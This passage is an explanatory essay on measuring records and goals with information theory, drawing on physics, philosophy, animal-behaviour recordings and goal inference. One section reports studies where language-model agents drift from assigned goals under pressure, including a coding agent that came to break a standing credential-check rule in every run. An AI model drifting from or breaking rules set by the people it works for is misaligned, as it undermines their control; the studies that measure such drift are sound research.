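where the sum runs over all steps i from 1 to n. Each term measures how much the X sequence so far helps to predict the next Y, for someone who already knows all the earlier Ys. Unlike mutual information, it has a direction, and the two directions add up to the total:

I(X_{1:n}; Y_{1:n}) = I(X_{1:n} → Y_{1:n}) + I(Y_{1:n} ↪ X_{1:n})

The hooked arrow denotes the same kind of sum in reverse, in which only Ys from before step i can help to predict X_i.

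For example, suppose a random device lights a lamp in room A or room B at each step, and at the next step the worker goes to the room with the lit lamp nine times in ten. Each lamp gives 0.531 bits of information about her next location, but her location gives none about which lamp will light next. Suppose instead that she picks a room by a fair coin toss at each step, and a motion sensor lights the lamp in whichever room she is in. Her location then gives 1 bit per step about which lamp is lit, and the lamps give no information about where she will go next.

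Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, and its empowerment as the directed information from its actions to its observations. They also extend directed information to any two stretches of time, so it can measure how much one week's observations affect the next week's actions. Each quantity has an actual form, for one agent in one environment, and a potential form, which is the maximum over a set of environments for plasticity or a set of agents for empowerment.

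Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof is short. In their framework, an agent is a rule that takes the history so far and gives probabilities for the next action, and an environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation. If we swap the names "action" and "observation", each becomes the other. When Alice and Bob play poker, for instance, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's influence over Bob is the same quantity as Bob's openness to influence by Alice.

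The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it has a less obvious consequence. Over the same n steps, the two directions have to share a limited total:

plasticity + empowerment ≤ n × log₂(the smaller of the number of possible actions and the number of possible observations)

With two rooms and two lamps, the limit is 1 bit per step. Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random, so the mouse can learn the most there. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn nothing from the light beyond what it has already decided. An agent can still do both by alternating between periods of learning and control.

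In a follow-up, *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) tried to find the behaviour that maximises plasticity. They reward an agent at each step for the information the new state gives about its next action, beyond what the previous state and action already give. In a grid with two rooms, one where every move lands the agent in a random cell and one where its moves work normally, the agent heads for the random room because only unpredictable events can give it new information. In a smaller world with two states and two actions, the best policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Lucas and Precup note that their reward doesn't perfectly match Abel and colleagues' definition, since policies that earned the same reward sometimes differed in total plasticity.

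Empowerment is zero here even though, in one of the two states, the agent's choice of action strongly affects what happens next. The policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the actions add no information once the states are known. For the same reason, a thermostat that always turns on the heating below 20 degrees has zero actual empowerment, although it controls the temperature of the house. Similarly, plasticity is zero for every agent in a deterministic environment, however closely the agent responds to what it observes. In both cases there is influence but no variation to measure it by, as when the manager sends every worker to room A. The potential form avoids the thermostat's zero by considering other agents that could have been in its place.

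Neither quantity identifies a goal. The worker who tosses a coin and sets off the motion sensor has one bit of empowerment per step, although she isn't trying to light any particular lamp. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that comes closer to distinguishing records from goals. It uses the agent's internal state instead of its actions, so it measures how much observations shape what the agent stores. Measuring in the opposite direction would give the information that flows from the stored state to later observations.

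But directed information still measures prediction, so it can be positive even when one sequence has no effect on the other. The directed information from the cook's pad to the worker's location is 0.531 bits at the first step, because the rota affects both and appears in neither sequence. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that nothing exists outside the agent and its environment. Something is always missing from a real recording, so changing the inner state remains the safer test.

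### Why records are of the past

We can use a similar intervention to test whether a state is a record of an event, by changing the event and seeing whether the state changes with it. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, use this idea to explain why we remember the past and not the future, even though the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time.

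They imagine a sealed box with two chambers joined by a narrow gap. Most of the gas particles start on the left. A small rotor in the gap turns one notch whenever a particle passes, forwards for a crossing to the right and backwards for a crossing to the left. If we know the rotor's starting position, its present position gives the net number of particles that have crossed to the right so far. If we knew its final position, its present position would equally give the net number still to cross, so in principle the rotor is as good a record of the future as of the past.

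The difference appears when we change the particles slightly. If we nudge them at the start and leave the rotor alone, they take different paths, but the rotor still counts them correctly, so it can record many different histories. If we instead nudge them at the end and work backwards, the result is different. Running the particles backwards from their exact final positions and speeds would return most of the gas to the left chamber, but after almost any nudge it would not. The rotor therefore works as a record of the future for that exact history, but for almost none of the slightly different ones.

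Mlodinow and Brun use the term "generality" for the requirement that a memory must be able to record more than one thing. This requirement also rules out coincidences. Someone could calculate all the crossings in advance and build a separate meter that displays the right number at every moment without touching the gas. The meter would match the rotor until somebody nudged a particle.

Prediction is still possible, but it becomes less accurate with time, unlike a record. We can estimate how the imbalance between the two chambers will shrink from the number of particles now in each, but Mlodinow and Brun expect the accuracy of such estimates to fall exponentially. The rotor's count of past crossings stays exact. As a comparison, they note that we know the last day of Julius Caesar's life in detail more than 2,000 years later, but can't predict a famous person's day even a short time ahead.

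Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, objects that a random nudge at the start is an unrealistic model of uncertainty. It would make the gas spread out towards earlier times as well as later ones, which conflicts with our knowledge that the early universe was orderly. He also asks how anyone comes to know the rotor's starting position, and notes that the argument doesn't apply once the gas has spread out evenly. These are fair objections to the explanation, but they don't undermine generality as a way to recognise a record, which Ebtekar agrees captures a valid intuition.

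Ebtekar argues that the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system does not fall, can't explain records by itself. For two systems A and B,

H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A; B)

Under the second law, the left side can't fall. That alone would allow a diary in a locked drawer to gain one bit of information about the weather outside, as long as the entropy of the diary or the weather rose by at least one bit. The data processing inequality rules this out, because it implies that two systems can gain information about each other only by interacting. Ebtekar proves that both rules hold in a family of model universes whose detailed laws are reversible, provided the universes start in a suitable way.

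His simplest example has two systems that interact once:

A_0 → A_1 → A_2 → A_3

B_0 → B_1 → B_2 → B_3

with one extra arrow from A_1 to B_2. If A forgets its state completely at every step, as fast-changing weather nearly does, then B can share information with A only as it was at step 1, and only from step 2 onwards. So B's information about A is about the past.

Ebtekar points out that we can read the extra arrow as B recording A or as A intervening on B. This explains why records and goals seem like mirror images. The arrow is a record when it runs from an event outside the agent to a state inside it, and an action when it runs from a state inside the agent to an event outside. In both cases the influence runs from earlier to later. Pushing a pendulum to the left changes where it will be a second from now but not where it was a second ago, even though its swing looks the same forwards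 and backwards in time.

Forecasts also fit this picture. The eclipse table shares information with future eclipses because both depend on the past positions of the earth and the moon. Hartle notes that the astronomical observations behind such a table were already a record of the future eclipses in his sense, and that the calculation converts them into a more convenient form. He argues that the second law of thermodynamics makes near-certain records of the future much rarer than records of the past. Such records of the future exist mainly for systems as regular as the solar system. A goal can make a later event predictable even in an irregular world, because the agent corrects for disturbances.

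### Fitting the world or changing it

Philosophers draw a related distinction, called "direction of fit", between states that should fit the world, such as beliefs, and states that the world should be made to fit, such as desires. In 1957 Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man should change what is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the detective should correct the notes.

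The intervention usually gives the same answers as direction of fit. If we add butter to the shopping list, the man puts butter in his basket, but if we add it to the detective's notes, the basket doesn't change. The two can disagree because the intervention shows only what does change, not what ought to. If the man forgets to look at his list, the basket should still match it, even though altering the list has no effect.

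Direction of fit is also independent of time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* groups expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire. Expecting a recession next year is therefore a belief-like attitude to the future, while hoping that a letter arrived yesterday is a desire-like attitude to the past. Someone with that hope can no longer affect whether the letter arrived, so the proposal that goals share information with later events covers only desires that the agent can still act on.

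Work on signalling tries to draw the distinction using only information. In a signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver chooses an act in response. Franke's *Signal meaning* explains that, for Lewis, a signal's indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. Every signal in the simplest game therefore has both.

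Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, separates statements from commands by whether the receiver or the sender of a signal has to work out what to do, an idea that comes from Lewis. When a vervet monkey gives the alarm call for a snake, the others stand up and look around before deciding how to respond, so the call resembles a statement. When it gives the call for a leopard, they run straight up a tree, so the call resembles a command. Huttegger treats the difference as a matter of degree.

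In *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, Chen (2025) reviews Kevin Zollman's objection to Huttegger's model. Every signal in the model gives perfect information about both the state and the act, whereas a command should let us predict what the receiver will do without revealing everything about the state. Zollman proposed a game with two receivers who must do different things. The sender can either send both receivers the same signal, which describes the state and leaves each to play a different part, or send each a separate signal that names its act. If we intercept one signal without knowing which receiver it was for, a shared signal gives 1 bit about the state and none about the act, while a separate signal gives none about the state and 1 bit about the act. If we know who the receiver is, either kind gives 1 bit about each, so the distinction depends on what the observer already knows.

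Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply signalling games to signals inside a single body. Many different conditions cause pain, but most of them call for much the same response, which is to protect the part that hurts. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, call any mental state indicative if it is more informative about the world than about behaviour, and imperative if the reverse is true. Seeing a tree is indicative because it reveals a lot about the world and little about what the person will do next. A command from the brain to move a hand is imperative because it reveals a lot about what the person will do next and little about the world.

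The rule can fail to give the intended answer if we compare bits. Suppose a foot can be in eight equally likely conditions, four harmful ones that hurt and four harmless ones that don't, and the person rests it if and only if it hurts. The pain gives 1 bit about the condition and 1 bit about the act, which is a tie. A signal that depends only on the state of the world, without noise, can never give more bits about the act than about the state, because all the information it contains is about the state. We get the intended answer if we compare fractions instead, since the pain removes all of the uncertainty about the act but only a third of the uncertainty about the condition.

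A signal can also carry more bits about the act if something besides the outside world helps to determine the signal. Martínez and Barlassina mention the agent's own goals as one such influence. This fits the worker, since the view from the corridor doesn't determine which way she will turn at the fork. But random noise in the signal would have the same effect, so a faulty pain nerve could count as more imperative than a healthy one. Martínez and Barlassina treat the rule as fallible evidence about content, not as a definition.

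### When a state does both

Many mental states both describe the world and direct behaviour. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after a fictional animal with a head at each end. In *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, Martínez describes the mind as gradually turning information about the world into a decision about what to do. States near the senses carry more information about the world, states near the muscles carry more about behaviour, and those in between carry a good deal of both. On this view, there is no sharp boundary between records and goals.

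One role can sometimes persist without the other. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, can recognise the type, location and strength of a painful stimulus, yet they may smile or laugh during the test and do nothing to protect themselves. The philosopher Nikola Grahek explained this as a broken connection between the brain areas that register the stimulus and those that give it emotional significance. Martínez thinks that dividing the brain into two such areas is too simple, but agrees that information about damage normally feeds into a later stage that motivates action. If so, something like a record can survive after losing most of its influence on behaviour.

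The worker's note is also both a record and a goal. It records what the manager decided that morning, so if the worker finds that she copied the decision down wrongly, she should correct the note. It is also an instruction, so if she finds herself in the wrong room, she should move. Whether the note counts as a record or a goal depends on which we compare it with, the manager's decision or the worker's location.

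The answer also depends on the time. Until five o'clock, changing the note changes where she goes. After she has left for home, the note still gives 1 bit of information about the manager's decision and 0.531 bits about any glance at her during the day, but changing it no longer affects where anyone goes.

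## What do long records of real behaviour show?

Researchers studying real animals have no rota to consult, so they look for lasting information by filming the animals for as long as they can and testing whether what an animal does now is statistically connected to what it does much later. The hard part is explaining such a connection, because many things besides a goal can last.

### Fifty-nine flies

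*Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior* (Bialek and Shaevitz, 2023) uses video of 59 fruit flies from an inbred laboratory stock. Each fly walked around a featureless arena for an hour while a camera took 100 frames a second. Software had sorted the flies' movements into 122 recurring states. Some are familiar, such as forms of grooming, and others have no everyday name.

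We can measure how much more often than chance a fly is in the same state at two times a given lag apart, but chance is hard to define here. If we use each fly's own average over the hour, the correlations have to add up to zero over that hour, even if the true correlations last longer. If we use the average over all the flies, any fly with slightly unusual habits will seem correlated with itself however long the lag.

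Bialek and Shaevitz therefore took a different route. They chose a window of time, measured the fraction of it that each fly spent in each state, and calculated how much these fractions varied from fly to fly. If all flies have the same long-run habits, the fractions differ only because the window is short, so the variance shrinks as the window grows. It halves with each doubling of the window if flies forget their past quickly, and shrinks more slowly if they don't. If flies have different habits, the variance stops shrinking at some level B. For a window of n frames, Bialek and Shaevitz fitted

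variance = A n^(−2D) + B

The correlation between a fly's states at two times falls in proportion to lag^(−2D), where lag is the time between them and D is called the scaling dimension.

The formula fitted the data very well for windows from seven seconds to an hour, with D = 0.180. The window grows about 500-fold over this range. If flies forgot quickly, the first term would shrink 500-fold too, but it shrank only about ninefold. The correlations therefore follow a power law across this range, with no sign of a typical time at which flies forget. A mixture of unrelated timescales can also produce a power law, but Bialek and Shaevitz think a simple mixture is unlikely here. They also estimated D from the lopsidedness of the variation between flies, which gave 0.181, and from pairs of successive frames, which gave 0.179.

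These figures are correlations, not amounts of information in bits. *Exploring a strongly non-Markovian animal behavior* (Alba et al., 2020) reports that the long memory of walking flies also appears in the mutual information between states at separate times. When a correlation is weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation. Each doubling of the lag reduces the flies' correlations by about 22%, so it should reduce the mutual information by about 39%.

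### Individual differences that look like memory

The second term, B, is there because each fly has what Bialek and Shaevitz call "an infinite memory of its own identity". If one fly grooms a little more than the others and we pool the data from all of them, seeing a fly groom now makes it more likely that the same fly will be grooming in an hour, even if no fly remembers anything for more than a second.

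It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer different tastes from slow movement. If identical wanderers each change room on one step in a hundred, and we watch them for 1,000 steps, the share of time that a wanderer spends in room A will typically differ from one half by about 15 percentage points. If the steps were independent, it would differ by only 1.6 points. Someone who assumed independence would therefore wrongly conclude that the wanderers had different tastes in rooms.

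An hour was too short to average out the slow correlations in the flies' behaviour. Bialek and Shaevitz say that the variance between flies, calculated from frequencies over the full hour, is about five times their best estimate of the real individual differences. (The constants in their fitted curve imply a ratio of about 2.6, which is still an overestimate.) They estimate that individual differences make up less than 1% of the total variance in behaviour.

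That estimate depends on the power law continuing beyond the hour, because the variance had not clearly levelled off by then. The flies were also inbred and lived in a laboratory, so wild flies may differ more.

Leighton and Lynn (2025), in *Decomposing Non-Markovian History Dependence*, used longer recordings of 45 flies, lasting several days, and reduced each fly's behaviour to two states, active and inactive. The correlations followed a power law over five orders of magnitude in time, with an exponent of about 0.18. Leighton and Lynn describe this as consistent with earlier work, but the 0.18 in that work was a scaling dimension, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.36. The correlations in their data therefore fade considerably more slowly than those in the hour-long films.

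They also asked whether flies' behaviour really depends on the distant past, or whether the distant past matters only through what came after it. They measured how much the state k steps ago helps to predict the next state for someone who already knows everything in between:

I_k = I(X_t; X_{t−k} | X_{t−1}, …, X_{t−k+1})

For a Markov chain, only I_1 is above zero. For the worker with a permanent assignment, I_1 is 0.320 bits, I_2 is 0.091 bits, and the later terms keep shrinking. Her assignment still affects her behaviour as much as before, but most of it can already be inferred from her recent rooms. A rapid fall in I_k therefore doesn't rule out a lasting influence on behaviour.

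In the flies, I_k fell as a power of k, with an exponent of about 2.3, and the curve had the same shape whether a step lasted a fraction of a second or a minute. Dependence on earlier steps was strongest when the steps were about seven seconds apart. Leighton and Lynn note that this is similar to the span of a fly's working memory. The part of the past that adds most to a prediction therefore seems quite recent, even though the correlations extend over much longer lags.

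### Worms that slowly change their habits

A lasting correlation in behaviour may come from something that drifts. In *Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior*, Costa, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) studied 12 roundworms (*C. elegans*) as each explored a plate for 35 minutes. A worm alternates between "runs", when it moves fairly straight, and "pirouettes", when it reverses and turns. The researchers first fitted a model with fixed probabilities of switching between the two. The model reproduced the worms' behaviour for about ten seconds, but the real worms made more very long runs and pirouettes than it predicted (a "heavy tail"), and their behaviour stayed correlated for much longer.

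They then let the model's parameters change over the 35 minutes, and both discrepancies disappeared. The worms had been making fewer and fewer pirouettes, which took them farther from where they started. Earlier experiments had found that worms do this after someone removes their food.

The mathematics resembles that of the bead in two wells, except that the height of the ridge between them slowly changes. While the ridge has a given height, the bead escapes at some rate ω, and the lengths of its stays follow an exponential distribution, ω e^(−ωt). Each extra unit of height divides ω by the same factor. So if all heights in a wide range are equally common, the share of time spent near a given rate is proportional to 1/ω. The bead also completes more stays when ω is high, in proportion to ω. Averaging over all the rates gives

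f(t) ∝ ∫ (1/ω) × ω × ω e^(−ωt) dω = 1/t²

The length of each stay is drawn from an exponential distribution, but together the lengths follow a power law. Costa and colleagues note that biologists have found exponents close to 2 in animals from rats to basking sharks, and that some have attributed them to natural selection for efficient searching. The worm data suggest that a gradual change of habits may be enough to produce such exponents.

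Costa and colleagues tested this on seven worms with a mutation in the gene *npr-1*. The mutants' rate of pirouettes stayed constant, the heavy tail was missing, and correlations vanished within a minute. This supports the explanation well, but the mutants were on a patch of food and the normal worms were not, so the mutation may not be the only cause. The heavy tail was present in 11 zebrafish larvae that repeatedly saw a dot chasing them. Their habits changed gradually over an hour, probably because they were getting used to the dot.

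Costa and colleagues suspect that the power law in flies also comes from internal states that change over an hour or so. They treat individuality as an extreme case, a state that changes too slowly for anyone to observe the change. On this view, whether a state counts as a slowly changing mood or a fixed trait depends on the length of the recording.

Neither the fly study nor the worm study identifies a goal or varies one. The worms were presumably all looking for food, so their behaviour could not carry information about which goal they had. Their way of searching lasted. In the flies, what lasted could be hunger, tiredness, a goal or something else.

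The animals with the most obvious goal were pregnant pigs. Harnos, Horváth and colleagues (*Scaling and Intermittency in Animal Behavior*) filmed 27 of them during the 24 hours before they gave birth, when instinct drives a pig to build a nest. The time t that a pig spent on one activity followed a distribution proportional to 1/(t + 21.3)², with t in seconds. An activity that had lasted one minute had an even chance of continuing for about 80 more seconds, and one that had lasted ten minutes had an even chance of continuing for about ten more minutes. But every pig had the same instinct, so the study can't separate the effect of the goal from the effect of the species. The surroundings did vary, and in crates with no straw or space to build, pigs paused to rest while nosing the floor.

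### Agents with assigned goals

Researchers can set a language model's goal by writing it in the instructions. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Some stocks suited one goal and some the other, so a model's purchases showed which goal it was following.

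In one experiment, agents traded for 30 simulated quarters while receiving emails and news stories that favoured the opposite goal, but no order to switch. The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents that the stated goal was their "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

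In the experiments where agents had to switch back from a temporary goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable stocks after the switch in any of 240 runs, even when the temporary phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Most agents were worse at selling the stocks they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing new ones.

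Newer models stay on their goals better. *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the 30-quarter test with more explicit instructions, and every model except GPT-4o mini stayed almost perfectly on its goal. It then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued to drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. So for some models, the record of earlier actions can outweigh a goal that is still in the instructions.

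Both trading studies measure adherence, or how closely an agent sticks to its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues assigned two opposite goals, which a test of goal information requires, but they scored each one separately. The emails they used to pressure the agents also always opposed the assigned goal, so any difference in behaviour between the two groups could come from the emails instead of the instructions.

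*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Its agents carried out 12 programming tasks in a row under a standing rule. For example, one rule required the agent to recheck a user's credentials before each sensitive operation, for security, and the opposite rule required it to skip the recheck, for speed. The researchers tested each rule with and without code comments that opposed it, and ran each combination ten times.

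They report only how often agents broke each rule, but those rates also determine how much a single task reveals about which rule the agent had. If the two rules are equally common, the possibilities include:

| Agent's behaviour | Obeys "skip the check" | Obeys "check again" | Average adherence | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 bit |
| Lapses equally under both rules | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.189 bits |
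| Lapses only when told to skip | 50% | 100% | 75% | 0.311 bits |
| Always checks, whatever the rule | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 bit |

GPT-5 mini moved from the first row to the fourth. When its rule was to skip the check and the comments argued for security, it obeyed at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. When its rule was to check again, it rarely lapsed. By the ninth task, an onlooker could therefore learn almost nothing about which rule the agent had been given from whether it checked. Someone who tested only the security rule would have found excellent adherence and missed this change.

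Given a similar pair of rules about whether to anonymize users' data, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke either rule without pressure. In all 12 tasks, their code would have given an observer nearly one full bit of information about which rule they had been assigned. This is probably the clearest case so far of an assigned goal leaving a lasting trace, although 12 tasks is a short run and a rule about one line of code is a very narrow goal.

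### Runs of a thousand steps

Much longer runs exist, but their designers were studying other questions. *Vending-Bench* (early 2025) found that every model it tested sometimes went off course when managing a simulated business for a long time. Typically an agent misread its situation, such as by believing an order had already arrived, and then got stuck in a loop or gave up. These breakdowns were not directly related to the agent's memory filling up.

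*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that built video games from written specifications, which took about 1,000 model calls on average. Another language model reviewed samples of each agent's operations and judged whether they still served the task. Over full runs, between 96% and 100% of the sampled operations did. On the largest games, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% in every quarter of the run, and Kimi K3 rose from 84.5% in the first quarter to 96.2% in the last.

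Bai and colleagues also checked whether agents kept to the plan they had made before starting. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter, although all its sampled work still served the goal. Most of the departures were additions approved along the way. We would expect this if plans don't last as long as the goals they serve. It also illustrates the practical problem, raised in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), that testers have no standard criterion for telling drift from sensible adaptation.

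The reviewer in the game-building study knew the task and judged how well the agent kept to it. With 108 different specifications, an agent's late operations could in principle carry up to 6.75 bits of information about which one it had received, but nobody calculated how much they did carry. Some of that information would come from the half-finished game in the agent's folder. An agent that finds a racing circuit there will probably go on building a racing game, whatever it remembers of its instructions.

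Kimi K3 did worse in *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. When an agent's history became too long, the software replaced it with a summary. In one run, Kimi K3 correctly identified its objective, which was on a rooftop. After a summary, it began pursuing a driving objective instead, and a later summary left out the original goal.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between models' predicted words and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference because it had the user's original goal and stayed close to it. The gap levelled off instead of growing, and reminders of the goal reduced it. But the conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a model that pursued the goal perfectly in different words could still show a large gap.

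Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, came closest to varying the assigned goal over a long run, though they assigned characters, which are more manners of speaking than goals. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models gradually went back to behaving as they did without a character, and did so faster when users asked for help with ordinary tasks than when they asked about the character. A reply can carry at most 3 bits about which of the eight characters the model is playing. If all eight are approaching the same default, that information must be shrinking, but the researchers didn't measure it.

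### Information that is not there

Estimates of goal information from recordings like these tend to be too high. The simplest method is to count how often each combination of values occurs and put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain why this gives an overestimate. Even if two variables are unrelated, the frequencies in a limited sample almost never exactly match what independence predicts, and the formula counts any chance difference as information. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the estimate can't fall below zero.

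For two variables with r and s possible values and n independent observations, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the approximate bias as (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n in natural units, or in bits

bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2)

Suppose we watch 50 wanderers and note where each one is at the start and five steps later. The true lagged information is about 0.00008 bits, but the bias is 0.014 bits, nearly 200 times as much. With the flies' 122 states, the bias would be about 0.1 bits even with 100,000 independent pairs of observations, if every combination could occur. The 59 films contain 21 million frames, but successive frames are almost identical, so they provide far fewer independent observations. Whole trajectories are even harder to analyse because a history of 20 steps with two states has about a million possible versions.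 This is why Leighton and Lynn needed days of recording and a correction for limited data to analyse histories of about that length.

One remedy is to shuffle the goals randomly among the recordings, which destroys any real connection between them, and calculate the information again. Whatever remains is due to chance and can be subtracted. *Information and Protein Interfaces* tested this on contacts between atoms in proteins. The raw estimate fell steadily as the sample grew, but from about 8,000 contacts onward the corrected one stayed close to the value for the full sample of 156,566. Ince and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to repeat the calculation on halves and quarters of the data and extrapolate to an unlimited sample.

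A shuffle test is reliable only if it shuffles the goal assignments among the workers who received them. Suppose 20 workers ignore their orders, but each consistently prefers one of two rooms, A or B, and spends 90% of its steps there. The manager sends half of them to A and half to B, and we watch each one for 1,000 steps. By chance, one group will usually contain more workers who prefer A, which creates about 0.023 bits of apparent goal information on average. If we shuffle the 20,000 observations individually, we get only about 0.00004 bits, so the 0.023 bits look like a real effect. If we shuffle the assignments among the 20 workers and keep each worker's observations together, we get about 0.023 bits again, which shows that chance can explain the result. The second shuffle is correct because the data contain only 20 independent workers, however long we watch them.

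Testing on held-out individuals protects against the same mistake. A researcher trains a program to predict the goal from the behaviour of some workers, then tests it on workers it has never seen. If the same workers appeared in both groups, the program could learn to recognise each one by her walk and simply remember her assignment. With new workers it has to rely on signs of the goal that people share. If q is the probability that the program gives to the true goal, then on average

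H(G) + ⟨log₂ q⟩ ≤ I(G; X)

so the estimate tends to be too low instead of too high. Bialek and Shaevitz did something related when they repeated their analysis on 1,000 random halves of their flies. They used the halves to estimate the margin of error and not to predict one group from the other, but the small spread does suggest that the power law doesn't depend on a few unusual flies.

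## How much can an observer infer about a goal from a long trajectory?

Suppose we want to know where the manager sent one particular worker this morning. Goal information tells us how much we can expect to learn from watching her, on average. To work out what an actual series of sightings implies, we can use Bayes' rule. It multiplies the initial probability of each goal by the probability that an agent with that goal would have behaved as this one did:

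P(G | X_1, …, X_n) ∝ P(G) × P(X_1 | G) × … × P(X_n | G)

The symbol ∝ means that we then scale the results so that they add up to 1. We can multiply the probabilities of the sightings together only because the worker's locations are independent once her assignment is known. Each sighting in room A multiplies by nine the odds that she was sent there, and each sighting in B divides those odds by nine. After sightings in A, A and B, the odds are nine to one, the same as after a single sighting in A.

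Averaged over everything we might see, the information grows like this:

| Glance | Uncertainty about her room just before it | Goal information it adds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 bit | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 2nd | 0.680 bits | 0.211 bits | 0.742 bits |
| 3rd | 0.589 bits | 0.120 bits | 0.862 bits |
| 10th | 0.471 bits | 0.002 bits | 0.997 bits |

The chain rule for mutual information explains why later glances add less. It splits the total into what each glance adds to the ones before it, and for the worker the amount added by glance i is

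I(G; X_i | X_1, …, X_{i−1}) = H(X_i | X_1, …, X_{i−1}) − H(X_i | G)

The last term is always 0.469 bits, because even someone who has read the rota can't predict her occasional visits to the wrong room. The term before it shrinks as her earlier locations make the next one easier to guess, and by the tenth glance nearly all the remaining surprise comes from those visits to the wrong room.

Weak evidence can also add up if the goal lasts. Suppose a careless worker is in her assigned room only 55% of the time, so one glance gives 0.007 bits about her assignment. A hundred glances give about 0.49 bits and 500 give about 0.95, because they are all evidence about the same coin toss. If the manager tossed a new coin at every step, each glance would still give 0.007 bits about that step's assignment, but the other 499 glances would add nothing.

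### Inverse planning

We know how the worker's assignment affects her behaviour because we chose the probabilities. For a real agent, an observer needs a model of what each goal would lead the agent to do. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) derives one from a simple theory of planning. Every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so the best plan is the shortest path. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^{βQ}, where Q is minus the expected total penalty for reaching the goal if it starts with that action, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. Inverse planning uses this model and Bayes' rule to infer the agent's goal from its moves.

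Baker and colleagues compared the model with human judgement. They showed 16 people films of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a grid with three marked goals, and paused the films to ask how likely each goal was. In some films, a wall with a gap stood in the way. If the dot went around the wall, viewers rated a goal less likely when the dot could have reached it sooner through the gap. The same path lowered that goal's rating less when the wall was solid. An observer's inference from a path therefore depends on which other paths were available.

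### When the goal can change

Bayes' rule as written above treats old and new sightings alike, which is a mistake if the worker's assignment can change. Let q be the probability that she is currently assigned to A, and suppose that her assignment switches with probability p at each step. Before using the next sighting, the observer has to replace q with

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

This moves q towards one half. It does so more slowly when goals tend to last longer, so old evidence stays useful for longer. If no new evidence arrives, a slight leaning towards either room halves about every 34 steps with p at 0.01, and about every 350 steps with p at 0.001.

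The adjustment also limits how sure the observer can become. With p at 0.01, an endless run of sightings in A never raises the odds above about 792 to one. Two sightings in B then bring the odds back to about even, and a third makes B nine times as likely as A. An observer who assumes that assignments never change responds to a move much more slowly. After 100 steps, 90 of them in A, this observer gives A odds of 9^80 to one. If the manager then moves the worker to B, the odds take about another 100 steps to return to even.

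Baker and colleagues tested whether people make a similar adjustment. The table shows the correlation between each of three models and viewers' judgements. In the second experiment, viewers saw a longer path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point.

| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point |
|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The goal sometimes changes | 0.97 | 0.95 |
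| Only the latest move counts | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The last two models make similar predictions because the dot's latest move usually points towards its goal. They differ when that move is ambiguous. If the dot had gone around a wall instead of through its gap and was now heading somewhere between goals A and B, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the detour. The model that used only the latest move gave the two goals about equal probability. But if the dot then turned clearly towards B, viewers switched to B at once, while the model with a fixed goal still gave A the higher probability.

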